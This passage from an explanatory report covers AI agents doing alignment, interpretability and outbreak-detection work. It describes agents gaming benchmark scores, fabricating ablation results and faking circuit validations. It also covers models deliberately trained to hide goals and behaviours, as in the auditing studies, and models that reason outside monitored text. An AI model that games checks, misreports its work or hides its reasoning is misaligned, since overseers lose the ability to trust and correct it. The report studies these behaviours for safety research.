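Anthropic also tried the approach on a model close to production. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours and 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap using only about 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8, which had the full training, scores 72% on the same measure. The scores came from Petri, a tool that has one AI model try to provoke bad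 behavior from another in conversation and then grade its behavior. Because Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the Petri score, the 65% isn't an independent test.

Nobody tested whether the improvements would survive the long reinforcement learning that commercial models go through for other tasks. The ten failures do not include some that matter in deployed products, such as political bias. The researchers measured general ability only through math, general knowledge and instruction-following. Agents also have no score to improve when a failure is so new or rare that no benchmark exists for it, and the most dangerous failures may well be of this kind.

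### Which parts of alignment research will agents do first?

Both experiments used problems with a clear score, which much of alignment research lacks. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute separate crisp tasks, where experts agree on what counts as success, from fuzzy ones, where they may not. They argue that fuzzy tasks are more common in alignment than in capability research, which aims to make models more able. A developer can measure whether a new model writes better code, but nobody can safely give a very powerful model the chance to cause a disaster to see whether it would, so researchers have to test something else and judge what the result implies.

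Researchers also have to combine many such results. Suppose three tests would each miss a dangerous model 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three miss it only once in a thousand cases. If they share a blind spot, that could rise to one in ten, and a safety report that assumed independence would understate the risk by a factor of a hundred. Shared blind spots are more likely when copies of one AI model do the research. Training on human approval makes this worse, because it removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors, but here a company might release a dangerous model before that happens.

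Even if no such disaster happens, safety research could fall behind. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* compares five areas of safety research with five of capability research and scores each from 1 to 10 on how easily AI could speed it up. Capability research averages 6.45 and safety research 5.21. Alignment theory scores lowest, at 4.04, mainly because it is hard to tell whether a theorist is making progress. The forecast concludes that most areas of capability research will become ten times faster before safety research does.

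The numbers are rough, since they combine one person's judgment after about a week's work with ratings from AI models. They also partly support the opposite conclusion. Capability research scores far higher on feedback quality, at 7.5 against 3.4, but safety research depends much less on computing power and so has more to gain from extra labor. The forecast weights these two factors equally, and they nearly cancel out. Most of the remaining difference comes from safety's greater need for original insight, AI companies' weaker incentive to automate it, and the risk that a misaligned AI would sabotage it.

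One commenter on the forecast expects capability research to slow down once models can do tasks that take a week, because testing a new model on such tasks takes a long time. The commenter thinks much alignment research could still use short tasks. Chen and colleagues see the same problem in safety research, since the harder failures may appear only when an agent has been working for days. Their agents could try well over a hundred ideas because each took half an hour to train. Neither the commenter nor Chen and colleagues have evidence yet about which kind of research long tasks will slow down more.

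The usual reply to this worry is that automation frees people for conceptual work. If agents take over the well-specified experiments that fill 60% of a researcher's week, the time left for harder questions rises 2.5-fold, from 40% to 100%. Wen and colleagues hope for this, and expect that designing good measures of success will become the scarce skill. They chose their problem with this in mind, because a reliable way for weak teachers to train strong students might also help people train agents for fuzzy tasks. That hope remains unproven after the failed Sonnet 4 trial.

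Some of the freed time will go to checking the agents. The alignment team at Arcadia Impact describes three of its own automated studies in *automated alignment runs are hard to study*. In one, a researcher who knew the task well failed to notice that an agent had spent part of its time gaming the score. In another, which went better than planned, the agents reached the maximum score almost at once, so they invented new measures and eventually produced a correct and useful result.

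That second case is relevant to Import AI (2026)'s question of when machines will be able to propose good research directions themselves. Chen's agents could already propose them when people had set the goal and the scoring method. Arcadia's agents chose some of their own measures, and METR has also seen models improve at designing evaluations. The division of work between agents and people is therefore shifting, perhaps faster than the argument about fuzzy tasks suggests.

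Safety research will speed up, but it may not keep pace with capability research. Capability researchers have the same agents, and more of their tasks have the clear scores that suit agents best. A company could offset this by reserving computing power for safety, or by letting its safety staff use each new model first, as the forecast recommends.

### What outsiders can do with the code

Anthropic has published the code for both experiments, so others can check the results or use the agents on other problems. The package for the first experiment includes the data, the human-tuned methods and the scoring server. Users need an Anthropic account to run the agents, and their own or a rented GPU. SourcePulse warns that the simplest way of running the package may not stop an agent from reading the correct answers, so a careful group would use the more isolated set-up.

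A repeat of one of the ten smaller studies looks affordable for a university group. Five agents working for 48 hours at $4 an hour each would cost $960 in AI fees. Training 150 versions for half an hour each would take 75 hours on an H200, a high-end data-center GPU, plus the time for scoring. The week-long runs look less affordable, because each of the twelve agents had eight H100 GPUs, for a total of about 16,000 GPU-hours for one model. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the trials on Sonnet 4 or the early Opus 4.8, because the company keeps those models' parameters private.

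Outsiders could contribute most by writing benchmarks for failures that lack them, since the agents can't start without a benchmark. Anthropic has also released A3, an agent that needs only a user's request and an example of the unwanted response. It generates similar requests, sets some aside for testing, and trains the model on the rest. An outside group could use either tool to repair an open-weight model and publish the new version. A fix for a commercial model helps its users only if the developer adopts it.

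## Understanding what happens inside AI models

The agents in Anthropic's alignment experiments changed how a model behaved and measured the change, but nobody had to know what had changed inside it. Interpretability is the study of which computations inside an AI model produce its behavior. It might show whether a model that passes an honesty benchmark will also be honest in situations the benchmark doesn't cover.

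Developers design the training procedure, but they don't design what the model learns from it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people know about how models do it. They warn that this gap may widen as models grow, and say it isn't clear that current methods can deal with the most serious failures.

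### Neurons, features and circuits

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers. A neuron is a unit in one of these layers that combines the numbers it receives into a single new number, called its activation. The model's parameters, or weights, set how much each incoming number affects the activation.

Single neurons are hard to interpret because many of them respond to unrelated things, such as French text and equations. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activation across many neurons that ideally correspond to one concept each. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum:

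activations ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a feature, a fixed pattern across the neurons, and each f is the strength of that feature in the current text. Training pushes most of the f values to zero, so a few features account for any one piece of text. The autoencoder produces features without labels, so somebody has to work out what each one means.

A circuit is a group of connected neurons or features that carry out a step of a model's computation. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a circuit that Gao and colleagues found in a small model trained on Python code. In Python, text that opens with a double quotation mark must close with one. One neuron in the circuit responds to both single and double marks, while another has a positive activation for double marks and a negative one for single marks.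 Together they carry the information the model needs to close the text correctly.

Gao and colleagues needed about a day to find four such neurons by hand. Researchers have extracted millions of features from large models, and a million would take about 1,000 person-years at that rate. A researcher must propose each explanation, test it on text that might contradict it, and correct it. Nearly all of this time is research labor, because the experiments take seconds.

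### One automated loop, step by step

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando built a system called InterpAgent to do this work. One of its agents looks for features that might match a request such as "find features selective for Spanish text." It runs prompts in several languages through the model and tests statistically whether each feature is more active for some languages than for others. This produces many false leads. For Arabic and Hebrew, the agent found 3,394 candidates, and a language model that screened them kept six.

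Another agent then explains a chosen feature:

1. It starts from a short label, which a language model typically wrote after reading the texts that activated the feature most.
2. It writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature if the label is right, and 12 similar prompts that shouldn't.
3. It runs all 24 through the model and records the activations.
4. It scores the explanation in seven ways.
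5. It looks at the weakest scores and the prompts that went wrong, revises the explanation and tests it again.
6. If two different explanations do about equally well, it reports that the feature has more than one meaning.

Two of the seven scores come directly from the activations. One is a p-value, which indicates whether chance could easily explain the difference between the two sets of prompts. The other is Cohen's d, which measures the size of the difference:

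d = (average activation on expected prompts − average on controls) / standard deviation

A d above 0.8 counts as large.

The other five scores depend on language models reading the text. In the detection test, for example, a model sees the explanation and ten mixed examples, and guesses which five activated the feature. Its score combines precision, the share of its choices that are right, with recall, the share of the activating examples that it found:

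F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If it chooses six examples, including all five correct ones, its precision is 5/6, its recall is 1, and its F1 is 0.91. InterpAgent ranks the competing explanations on each of the seven scores and averages the ranks.

One feature of Gemma 2, an open-weight model from Google, was originally labeled "expressions of knowledge and understanding about technology", but the texts that activated it were in informal French. The best revised explanation mentioned the French, and d rose from 0 to 2.53.

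With GPT-4o mini, an inexpensive commercial model, the loop takes about three minutes and costs about $0.006 per feature, or roughly $6,000 for a million features. Each feature is a separate problem, so a thousand agents could finish the million in about two days without repeating one another's work. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando project a cost of $124,000 per million with the stronger GPT-5.4. That may be too low, since their projection for GPT-4o mini is a third of its measured cost.

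### Weak and strong evidence for the explanations

Each original explanation was ranked against four revised versions, so a revised version would come first 80% of the time if the ranking were random. On Gemma 2, a revised version came first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando take these rates as evidence that revision helps, but the rates don't show that the extra rounds improved the typical explanation.

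The French example also shows how noisy the scores can be. Another revised explanation had almost the same wording as the winner, but its d was −0.72, so the feature was less active on the expected prompts than on the controls. The agent most likely happened to write worse test prompts. With only 12 prompts in each group, the test can reject a good explanation or accept a poor one.

A comparison with human work is more convincing. People took a day to identify four neurons in Gao's Python model, and InterpAgent found two of them in under two minutes. But the researchers had already sorted the prompts by type of quotation mark, which was a strong hint about where to look.

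An even better test is to change a feature and watch the output, because this can show that the feature affects behavior. Gemma 2 completed "Hello, my name is" with Michael, a student in Iowa. When Marin-Llobet and Ferrando strengthened a Spanish feature, it completed the same prompt with Carlos, who was going to study in Costa Rica. InterpAgent can run such tests, but by default it doesn't use them to rank explanations.

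All of this work requires access to the model's weights, because the researcher has to read or change numbers inside the model. Commercial services normally return only text, so researchers outside the AI companies study open-weight models, even if the agent doing the research is a commercial model. Many of InterpAgent's experiments used a Gemma model with two billion parameters, and what works on a model that small may not work on the largest ones.

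### Agents that look for planted flaws

Safety teams want explanations that help them find what is wrong with a model. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an early test of this. Researchers had trained a model to pursue a goal and keep it secret, and three of four human teams had discovered the goal. Anthropic gave the same problem to an agent that could talk to the model, search its training data and inspect its features.

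The agent succeeded in only 13% of attempts and tended to stick with its first ideas even when they were wrong. When Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. That may overstate the agent's ability, since Anthropic had used the same model while developing it.

Anthropic built two other agents for the project. One wrote tests for a specified behavior, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished models with the behavior from models without it. The other held hundreds of conversations at once and found seven of ten planted behaviors, but people had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced. Anthropic used its agents in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.

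A larger test gives less support to Anthropic's conclusion that interpretability tools were key to finding the hidden goal. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviors and not to admit it. The behaviors included subtly favoring Russia's interests and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, investigated each version with different tools and could make ten guesses about the behavior.

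| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many prompts that make the model write the user's side | 53.2% |
| Many prompts with the start of the answer supplied | 51.6% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internals. Tools that need this access raised the average success rate from 40% to 47% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by about four points on the models that researchers had trained hardest not to confess. The attempt to make models more honest did worst because the models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false confessions.

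The agent sometimes failed to use a correct clue. One hidden behavior was to cheat on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of competition problems, which should have pointed the agent toward the cheating, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the "tool-to-agent gap" and think it may narrow as agents improve.

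Auditors with access to a model's weights can also retrain it slightly to reveal its hidden behaviors. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) trained a limited number of a model's parameters on a small, fixed set of examples. This revealed planted behaviors even when the researchers didn't know what triggered them. Nobody has yet compared the method with other auditing tools.

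### Do explanations predict what a model will do?

Planted flaws may be unusually easy to find, because narrow training tends to leave concepts unrelated to the prompt in the activations. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied mistakes and oddities that nobody had planted.

In one case, Gemma 3 had to explain a program containing this function:

```
function randomNum(max, min) {
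  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

`randomNum(10, 2)` returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and misstated it in 26 of 30 attempts. The names `max` and `min` evidently misled the model, because the error appeared in only one of 30 attempts after an agent renamed them `a` and `b`.

An explanation is useful in this sense if it helps someone predict the effect of such a change. Karvonen and colleagues used agents to find thousands of unexpected behaviors and try 5 to 15 changes to each prompt. They then gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed change, and asked it how likely the change was to alter the behavior. In some cases, Opus could also use one of three tools that read the model's activations: a sparse autoencoder, a system that describes activations in words, or a system that answers questions about them.

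None of the tools improved Opus's predictions, even after Claude Fable 5 spent a night adjusting the prompts and settings. They didn't help GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro either. The tools usually identified the relevant part of the prompt and the resulting behavior, but almost never the connection between them. When a change did affect the behavior, the verbal descriptions included the cause for only 0.6% of the claims. An explanation can therefore accurately describe what a model represents without identifying why the model acted as it did.

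The test covered only tools that read activations. Karvonen and colleagues excluded tools that change activations because using them comes close to running the experiment itself. Methods that trace circuits through the weights might find the missing connections, but some of the behaviors may be impossible to predict without trying the change.

Supporters of interpretability tools often reply that the tools are mainly useful for suggesting ideas, which people can then test in other ways. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases where a tool had suggested the cause of a strange behavior. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data contained badly translated examples. Opus could guess the cause in all four cases from a description of the behavior alone. Four cases are too few to rule out this use of the tools, but they suggest that researchers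 should ask a good model for its guesses before crediting the tool.

Cheap agents look more useful for the experiments on prompts. A full investigation costs $1 to $2 with Opus, and the open-weight Qwen3.5 can complete successful investigations for less than a tenth of that. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models on the results, and those models became much better at predicting how changes to a prompt would affect their own behavior. The improvement didn't seem to depend on any special knowledge the models had of their own workings, since a different model trained on the same data predicted just as well.

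### Can a machine check progress in interpretability?

Tan (2025), in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, calls the field a "dream problem" for research agents. The experiments need only a model and computing power, and researchers can test a claim about a component by switching it off (ablation). But his team also found agents that reported ablation studies their code didn't contain. Another agent "validated" a circuit by checking whether each component was on the agent's own list, without running the model.

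Tan's team is building an agent to review this work. It checks whether the code follows the research plan, whether another agent can reproduce the result, and whether the finding holds in new cases. The last check is the hardest, because even human reviewers disagree about what it means for a finding to generalize. Tan says nobody knows how to evaluate the reviewing agent. A proof checker avoids this problem because it can reject an invalid proof without judging whether the result is interesting.

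*Prospects for Alignment Automation* proposes testing interpretability methods on prediction tasks, which avoids the need to judge explanations. One agent studies a model and develops a method. A second agent then uses the method on tasks that the first has never seen, such as estimating how well the model could perform with the best possible prompt. The method scores higher if the second agent predicts more accurately, or with less computing, than it does without the method. The answers must take a lot of work to predict from behavior alone but little to confirm. About 25 tasks might be enough.

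An agent that made up an ablation study would gain nothing under this system, because the score doesn't depend on the agent's report. The proposal also rules out using a language model's judgment as the target, since agents would learn to exploit the model's biases. Five of InterpAgent's seven scores have that weakness.

Karvonen's test is close to what the proposal asks for. It measures a tool's benefit against a baseline, and the correct answers come from experiments. Since the data and code are public, agents could start using it now to develop better tools. But current tools fail the test, and one night of adjusting their settings didn't help. Inventing a new method is a much longer task, and *Prospects for Alignment Automation* predicts with 66% confidence that agents will manage it between 2027 and 2030.

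A high score still wouldn't guarantee that people understood the model any better. The proposal gives a 25% chance that the winning methods would be a collection of separate tricks with no general insight, and a 15% chance that methods based only on behavior would win. The questions for which interpretability matters most also have no scoring method. For example, if a model behaves well because it has noticed that it is being tested, but never says so, no simple change to the prompt will confirm that this is why.

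### Why AI companies want these tools now

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers use other models to read it for signs of trouble. This works only if the important reasoning appears in the text. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how such oversight might weaken. In December the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) followed up with results from its tests of new models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Monitors typically review an agent's actions as well as its written reasoning, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A monitor that sees only the actions may not notice a harmful plan until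 the agent has begun to carry it out.

OpenAI expects monitoring models through their written reasoning to get harder as they improve. Its *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better initial training makes models more able to solve problems without writing out the steps. Later training can also give them more control over what they write. OpenAI calls these imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor.

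Anthropic's interpretability team has changed its research plans partly for this reason. It used to concentrate on breaking models down completely into understandable parts. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says the team now favors work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting bad intentions that a model doesn't write down and finding the causes of unwanted behavior. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, a restricted model, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

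AI companies thus have their own reasons to pay for this research, and they can apply it to their own models without waiting for trials or permits. But most methods still explain a model's behavior without correcting it. *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026) proposes a system that would let a doctor, for example, ask why a model gave certain advice and request a correction. The system would find the responsible components, predict the side effects of changing them, and check the result. Outside researchers could build and test it on open-weight models.

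## Detecting outbreaks early

People who watch for epidemics hope to notice a new disease while few people have it, ideally before doctors see a pattern among their patients. Agents can run whole interpretability experiments because these require only a model and a computer, but epidemic monitoring requires someone to collect sewage, nasal swabs or air before there is anything to analyze.

### From sample to warning

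A warning from wastewater takes five steps:

1. Staff at a treatment plant collect untreated sewage, often in small amounts over 24 hours.
2. A laboratory extracts the genetic material and breaks it into short fragments. A sequencing machine works out the genetic code of each fragment, and each result is called a read.
3. Software compares the reads with databases of known organisms and flags any that look dangerous or strange.
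4. Experts examine the flagged reads and try to rule out harmless explanations.
5. Public health officials decide what to do.

Most wastewater programs use PCR, a test that copies a chosen stretch of genetic code until there is enough to detect. PCR is sensitive and fairly cheap, but it finds only what its designers chose to look for. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can reveal an unexpected organism. It has usually been slower and more expensive than PCR, though the Center for Health Security (2026), a research group at Johns Hopkins University, notes that costs have fallen.

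PCR can also miss a known virus that has mutated. In one example from SecureBio's *Metagenomics*, mutations in the COVID-19 virus stopped some tests from detecting one of its genes. But once scientists know a new virus's genetic sequence, PCR is the quickest way to look for it in many places.

The largest public collection of untargeted wastewater data comes from CASPER, a US network of laboratories that includes the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the USA* (2026) describes 1,206 samples from 27 sites, which together serve 13 million people. Trends in the data matched national trends for COVID-19, influenza A and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). CASPER also detected H5N1 bird flu during the first outbreaks in dairy cattle.

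Sequencing is less suited to measuring the exact size of an outbreak. In a preprint reviewed on PREreview, PCR measurements accounted for only 42% to 47% of the variation in SARS-CoV-2 read counts across 78 weekly samples.

As of March 2026, CASPER's fastest warning came seven days after the sample, according to SecureBio (2026). A local health partner learned on March 16 that a sample from March 9 contained measles virus. SecureBio thinks it can cut the time to five days, and eventually to three with heavy investment.

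### How many reads it takes to see a virus

Very little of the genetic material in sewage comes from viruses that infect people. In *High-throughput sequencing reveals the virome characteristics of wastewater in Gansu Province, China*, bacteria accounted for more than 97% of the reads, even though the laboratory had enriched the samples for viruses.

In *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues combined sequencing data from earlier studies with estimates of local infection rates to work out what share of reads would come from a virus in a week when 1% of people caught it. For SARS-CoV-2, the share ranged from 0.38 to 240 reads per billion, depending on the study.

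Call this share p. Each week's viral reads are proportional to that week's infections, so the running total depends on how many people have caught the virus so far. If a site sequences n reads every week, and c percent of the population has caught the virus, then

expected viral reads so far = n × p × c

Suppose analysts need 100 viral reads to be confident they have detected a virus, and want to detect it by the time 1% of people have caught it. If 240 of every billion reads are viral at that point, the site must sequence about 420 million reads a week (100 / 0.00000024). Detecting the virus at 0.01% would take 100 times as many, or 42 billion a week.

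Grimm and colleagues estimated the cost for one site, again with a threshold of 100 viral reads:

| Source of wastewater | Viral reads per billion | Weekly reads to detect at 1% | Yearly cost at 1% | Yearly cost at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern California | 240 | 430 million | $144,000 | $1.98 million |
| Southern California | about 60 | 1.7 billion | $271,000 | $7.87 million |
| Ohio | 0.38 | 260 billion | $11.8 million | over $1 billion |

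The differences probably come from laboratory methods and from the sewers themselves, for example how much stormwater enters them. Norovirus, a stomach virus that people shed in large amounts, is easier to find. Detecting a similar virus at 1% would cost between $52,200 and $141,000 a year.

CASPER sequences about a billion pairs of reads per sample, each pair from the two ends of one fragment. Counting a pair as one read, a site with weekly samples and Northern California's p would reach 100 viral reads when 0.42% of people had caught the virus, or 4,200 people in a city of a million. With Southern California's p, the threshold would be 1.7%. With Ohio's p, the site would never reach 100 viral reads, because everyone would have to catch the virus more than twice.

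Sequencing at this depth is now fairly cheap. *NAO Updates, July 2025* (2025), from the Nucleic Acid Observatory (now SecureBio Detection), gives a price of about $3 per billion bases, the letters of the genetic code. CASPER's samples average 288 billion bases, so sequencing one would cost about $860, or $45,000 a year for weekly samples. Grimm and colleagues' cheapest estimate for SARS-CoV-2 is three times as high for fewer than half as many reads, but it includes laboratory preparation and assumes that each site buys whole units of machine capacity, which a network can share.

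### What better algorithms can change

Better software can reduce the number of viral reads that analysts need to detect an outbreak. If they needed 10 instead of 100, a site could raise the alarm after a tenth as many infections. SecureBio's *Investigating the Sensitivity of Pooled Swab Sampling for Pathogen Early Detection* assumes that infections with the original SARS-CoV-2 doubled every three days. At that rate, needing a tenth as many reads gives about ten more days of warning, while doubling the sequencing budget gives three. Cutting the time from sample to warning from seven days to three would gain four days, as much as buying 2.5 times as many reads.

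A few reads may be enough to detect a known danger. CASPER's first detection of wild measles came from a single case among more than a million people. By March 2026 it had detected measles 21 times, but SecureBio can't yet say how sensitive the system is because it doesn't know how many cases CASPER missed.

Software can't detect a virus if the sequencer didn't read any of its genetic material. With Ohio's value of p and a billion reads a week, a site would have on average 0.38 reads from the virus by the time 1% of people had caught it, and about two times in three it would have none.

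A better sample can help more than better software. SecureBio's modeling suggests that pooled nasal swabs could be 10 to 100 times as sensitive as wastewater for a virus like SARS-CoV-2. SecureBio had collected over 16,000 swabs in Boston by March. Sewage from airplanes also looks promising. In SecureBio's preliminary results, human viruses made up a much larger share of reads from airplane sewage than from city sewage. McLaren (2026) explains in *New preprint* that detection can depend less on who is sampled than on how much other microbes obscure the viruses.

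Laboratories can also add probes that pull chosen viruses out of the sample before sequencing. In Northern California, this would cut the cost of detecting SARS-CoV-2 at 0.01% from $1.98 million a year to $69,100. But the probes in that study targeted about 40 known respiratory viruses and may make an unknown one harder to detect. Agents can suggest better probes and laboratory methods, but people still have to test them on real sewage.

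### Work that waits for experts

Skilled labor is scarce in this field. Psomopoulos et al. (2026) list the need for skilled staff as one of the obstacles to wastewater sequencing. As CASPER's data grew, SecureBio's reviewers risked getting more flagged reads than they could handle, and reviewing them left less time to improve the system.

SecureBio therefore had leading AI models do the first round of review. Each model received the flagged reads, notes from the analysis software and a set of criteria, and could use BLAST, a tool that searches databases for similar sequences. The models handled the clear-cut cases, which reduced the work for people by about 80%, so the same staff could review about five times as many flags.

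SecureBio's announcement doesn't name the models or give an error rate. The 80% figure measures labor saved, and the models could have saved that much while wrongly dismissing a dangerous read. SecureBio could measure how often this happens by mixing reads from engineered viruses into ordinary wastewater data and counting how many the models miss. Developers could also use this as an automatic test when improving the system, although a high score on known viruses wouldn't guarantee that the models would catch a new one.

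Some flags concern genetic engineering. SecureBio's software looks for chimeras, which are reads where a virus's genetic sequence runs directly into sequence from another source. In one case it found cytomegalovirus, a common human virus, joined to something synthetic. A second program searched for overlapping reads and joined them to the original read to show more of the surrounding sequence.

With help from a university laboratory, the team concluded that the virus was most likely waste from vaccine research (Nucleic Acid Observatory, 2025). SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning* says that research took place at one of the sites CASPER covers.

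This was an easy case because the source was nearby and nobody was trying to hide it. Tracing a weapon to its maker would be much harder. Agents could quickly compare its genetic sequence with published designs, patents and catalogues of laboratory materials, but a match would only be a lead, since anyone can copy a published design. Investigators would still need other evidence, but health officials can start to contain an outbreak before anyone knows who caused it.

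The genetic code of an unfamiliar natural virus may not match any known virus. The Institute for Progress proposes software that would predict the shape of the protein encoded by an unfamiliar sequencing read. If the shape resembled the protein that flu viruses use to enter cells, an agent would send the read to a person even without a match. The proposal has no test results so far.

False alarms become more common as a network grows. If a system raises one for every thousand samples, weekly sampling at 27 sites would produce about 1.4 false alarms a year, and at 1,000 sites it would produce one a week. Sequencing can resolve some of them. When CASPER found mumps downstream from an international airport, its genetic sequence exactly matched a vaccine strain that the US doesn't use, so the likely source was a recently vaccinated traveler.

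Other cases need information from outside the sample. During the 2024 outbreaks in dairy cows, several wastewater sites suddenly detected H5 flu, and health departments spent a lot of effort looking for human cases. The virus had come from milk processing plants and washing farm vehicles. An agent with access to maps of dairies and sewers might have suggested these sources much sooner.

*The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, recommends a national AI system that would combine wastewater, air, genomic and clinical data with reports of patients' symptoms. It also calls for better wastewater and air monitoring across the country, including in rural areas, and standard, approved metagenomic tests for patients. Agents could do much of the programming needed to connect the databases, but the organizations that own the data would still have to agree to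 share it.

### Whether detection also helps attackers

Outbreak detection is one of the more purely defensive technologies, though it has some risks. Unlike a software scan, which can reveal flaws that an attacker could use, a sewage scan mostly reveals infections that people already have.

CASPER publishes much of its data and lists many of its cities, so an attacker can see which places it doesn't cover. If developers also publish their software for spotting engineered viruses, an attacker could use it to check whether a virus would trigger an alarm. Even if the engineering went undetected, software could still detect the outbreak by looking for sequences that become more common from week to week. SecureBio's team had hoped to have such a system running by March 2025, but found that it first had to improve how its software handled rare and ambiguous reads.

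AI models that predict how an unfamiliar virus behaves are more worrying, because one that can predict whether a virus would spread well among people could help someone design a virus that does. The Belfer Center lists AI models of genomes and open databases of viral sequences among the tools that attackers could use. SecureBio's review shows that much of the routine work doesn't need such specialized models, so developers could restrict the riskiest ones without stopping most monitoring.

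### Sites and money in 2026

CASPER covers 13 million people, only about 4% of the US population. The National Wastewater Surveillance System, run by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), covers more than 100 million, but the Institute for Progress says current CDC funding is restricted to tests for chosen pathogens. In October 2026, CDC's *National Wastewater Data for Respiratory Viruses* (2026) still reported on influenza A, COVID-19 and RSV.

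That system's future is uncertain. Washington Examiner's *CDC wastewater surveillance funding drying up* (2026) reports that the system received more than $500 million in COVID-19 relief money between 2021 and 2024 and has never had a regular budget. By May 2026 it was running on what was left of the relief money. Public health groups asked Congress for at least $120 million to continue it, and senators from both parties backed a bill to expand it.

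The same article cites a RAND estimate that the system could bring a net benefit of nearly $1,500 per person, or about $500 billion nationally, in the first year of another pandemic like COVID-19. But the benefit depends on the disease. In RAND's *Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens*, environmental sampling was faster than wearable sensors or symptom reports, except for diseases that spread very easily or cause obvious symptoms.

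Metagenomic sequencing has better political prospects. The president's 2027 budget request includes Biothreat Radar, a CDC program that would sequence samples at ports of entry. In June, a House committee approved money for programs of this kind in a bill that also cut other health spending, according to R&D World. CDC currently tests airplane wastewater at only four airports, according to CBS News.

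The Institute for Progress proposes spending up to $100 million a year on a national system for detecting outbreaks. Of that, $44 million would pay for swabs from travelers at 20 airports. The institute estimates that these swabs could reveal a new respiratory disease before 0.015% of air travelers had caught it. Another $10 million would cover airplane wastewater at six airports, and $26 million would cover patients' samples that had tested negative for known diseases. These three programs total $80 million, so samples and sequencing would cost far more than the analysis that agents could make cheaper.

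The proposal would also make the data public within 24 hours. Officials would first need rules for removing human genetic material and for recording where and when each sample was collected. A shortage of programmers causes some of the delays in sharing. In mid-2025, SecureBio's team was still uploading its data by hand, and about 250 billion read pairs were waiting for the next upload.

Philanthropists pay for much of CASPER's work, and companies are running their own trials. *A National Viral Radar for a Global Mass Gathering* (Matus and Harrison, 2026) describes a metagenomic program that Biobot, a wastewater testing company, ran during the 2026 World Cup.

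Other countries are also at an early stage. In *Preparing for the unknown*, Cooke argues that British hospitals should make wider use of metagenomic methods, which so far exist only on a small scale. In October, the World Health Organization (WHO 2026) set a goal for every country to be able to detect and understand new health threats within 24 hours by 2030. Even CASPER, a well-equipped network, is far from that goal, with a record of seven days. The Institute for Progress allows up to 48 hours just for turning a wastewater sample into data, so even instant analysis wouldn't be enough to meet the goal through wastewater monitoring.

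### Acting on a signal

In 2025, a contractor that sequenced US wastewater found pieces of SARS-CoV-2's spike protein gene alongside an apparently synthetic genetic sequence. The contractor told health officials just before a holiday weekend that it couldn't rule out something malicious. Its report was full of technical terms and didn't explain how it had collected the sample. Experts took several days to determine that the sequence was laboratory contamination.

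*Why Metagenomic Surveillance Requires Investment in Decision-making Support, Not Just Technology* (Center for Health Security, 2026) says that when a pathogen is detected, officials have no standard way to decide how worried to be or what to do. The right response depends heavily on the setting. Anthrax in wastewater from Uvalde, Texas, is probably natural, while a detection of Nipah virus in Nashville is probably a laboratory error and calls for a second test.

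An agent could have written a clearer report in minutes and listed contamination among the likely explanations. It could also draft response plans and training exercises. But officials have to agree in advance on who may act and how much evidence they need, and accept the blame if they close an airport over a contaminated sample. Earlier false alarms make this harder. BioWatch, a US program to detect biological attacks, lost the trust of state and local officials partly because of false positives.

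PulseNet, a US network that tracks food poisoning, is a more encouraging example. It introduced standard methods, shared data systems and staff training when it adopted whole-genome sequencing. The Center for Health Security credits this approach with preventing an estimated 270,000 illnesses and saving $500 million a year. Officials who trace food poisoning to its source can recall the food. Against a new respiratory virus, they can isolate patients and trace contacts, but lasting protection would probably have to wait for a vaccine or drug.

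## Vaccines, drugs and other countermeasures to pandemics

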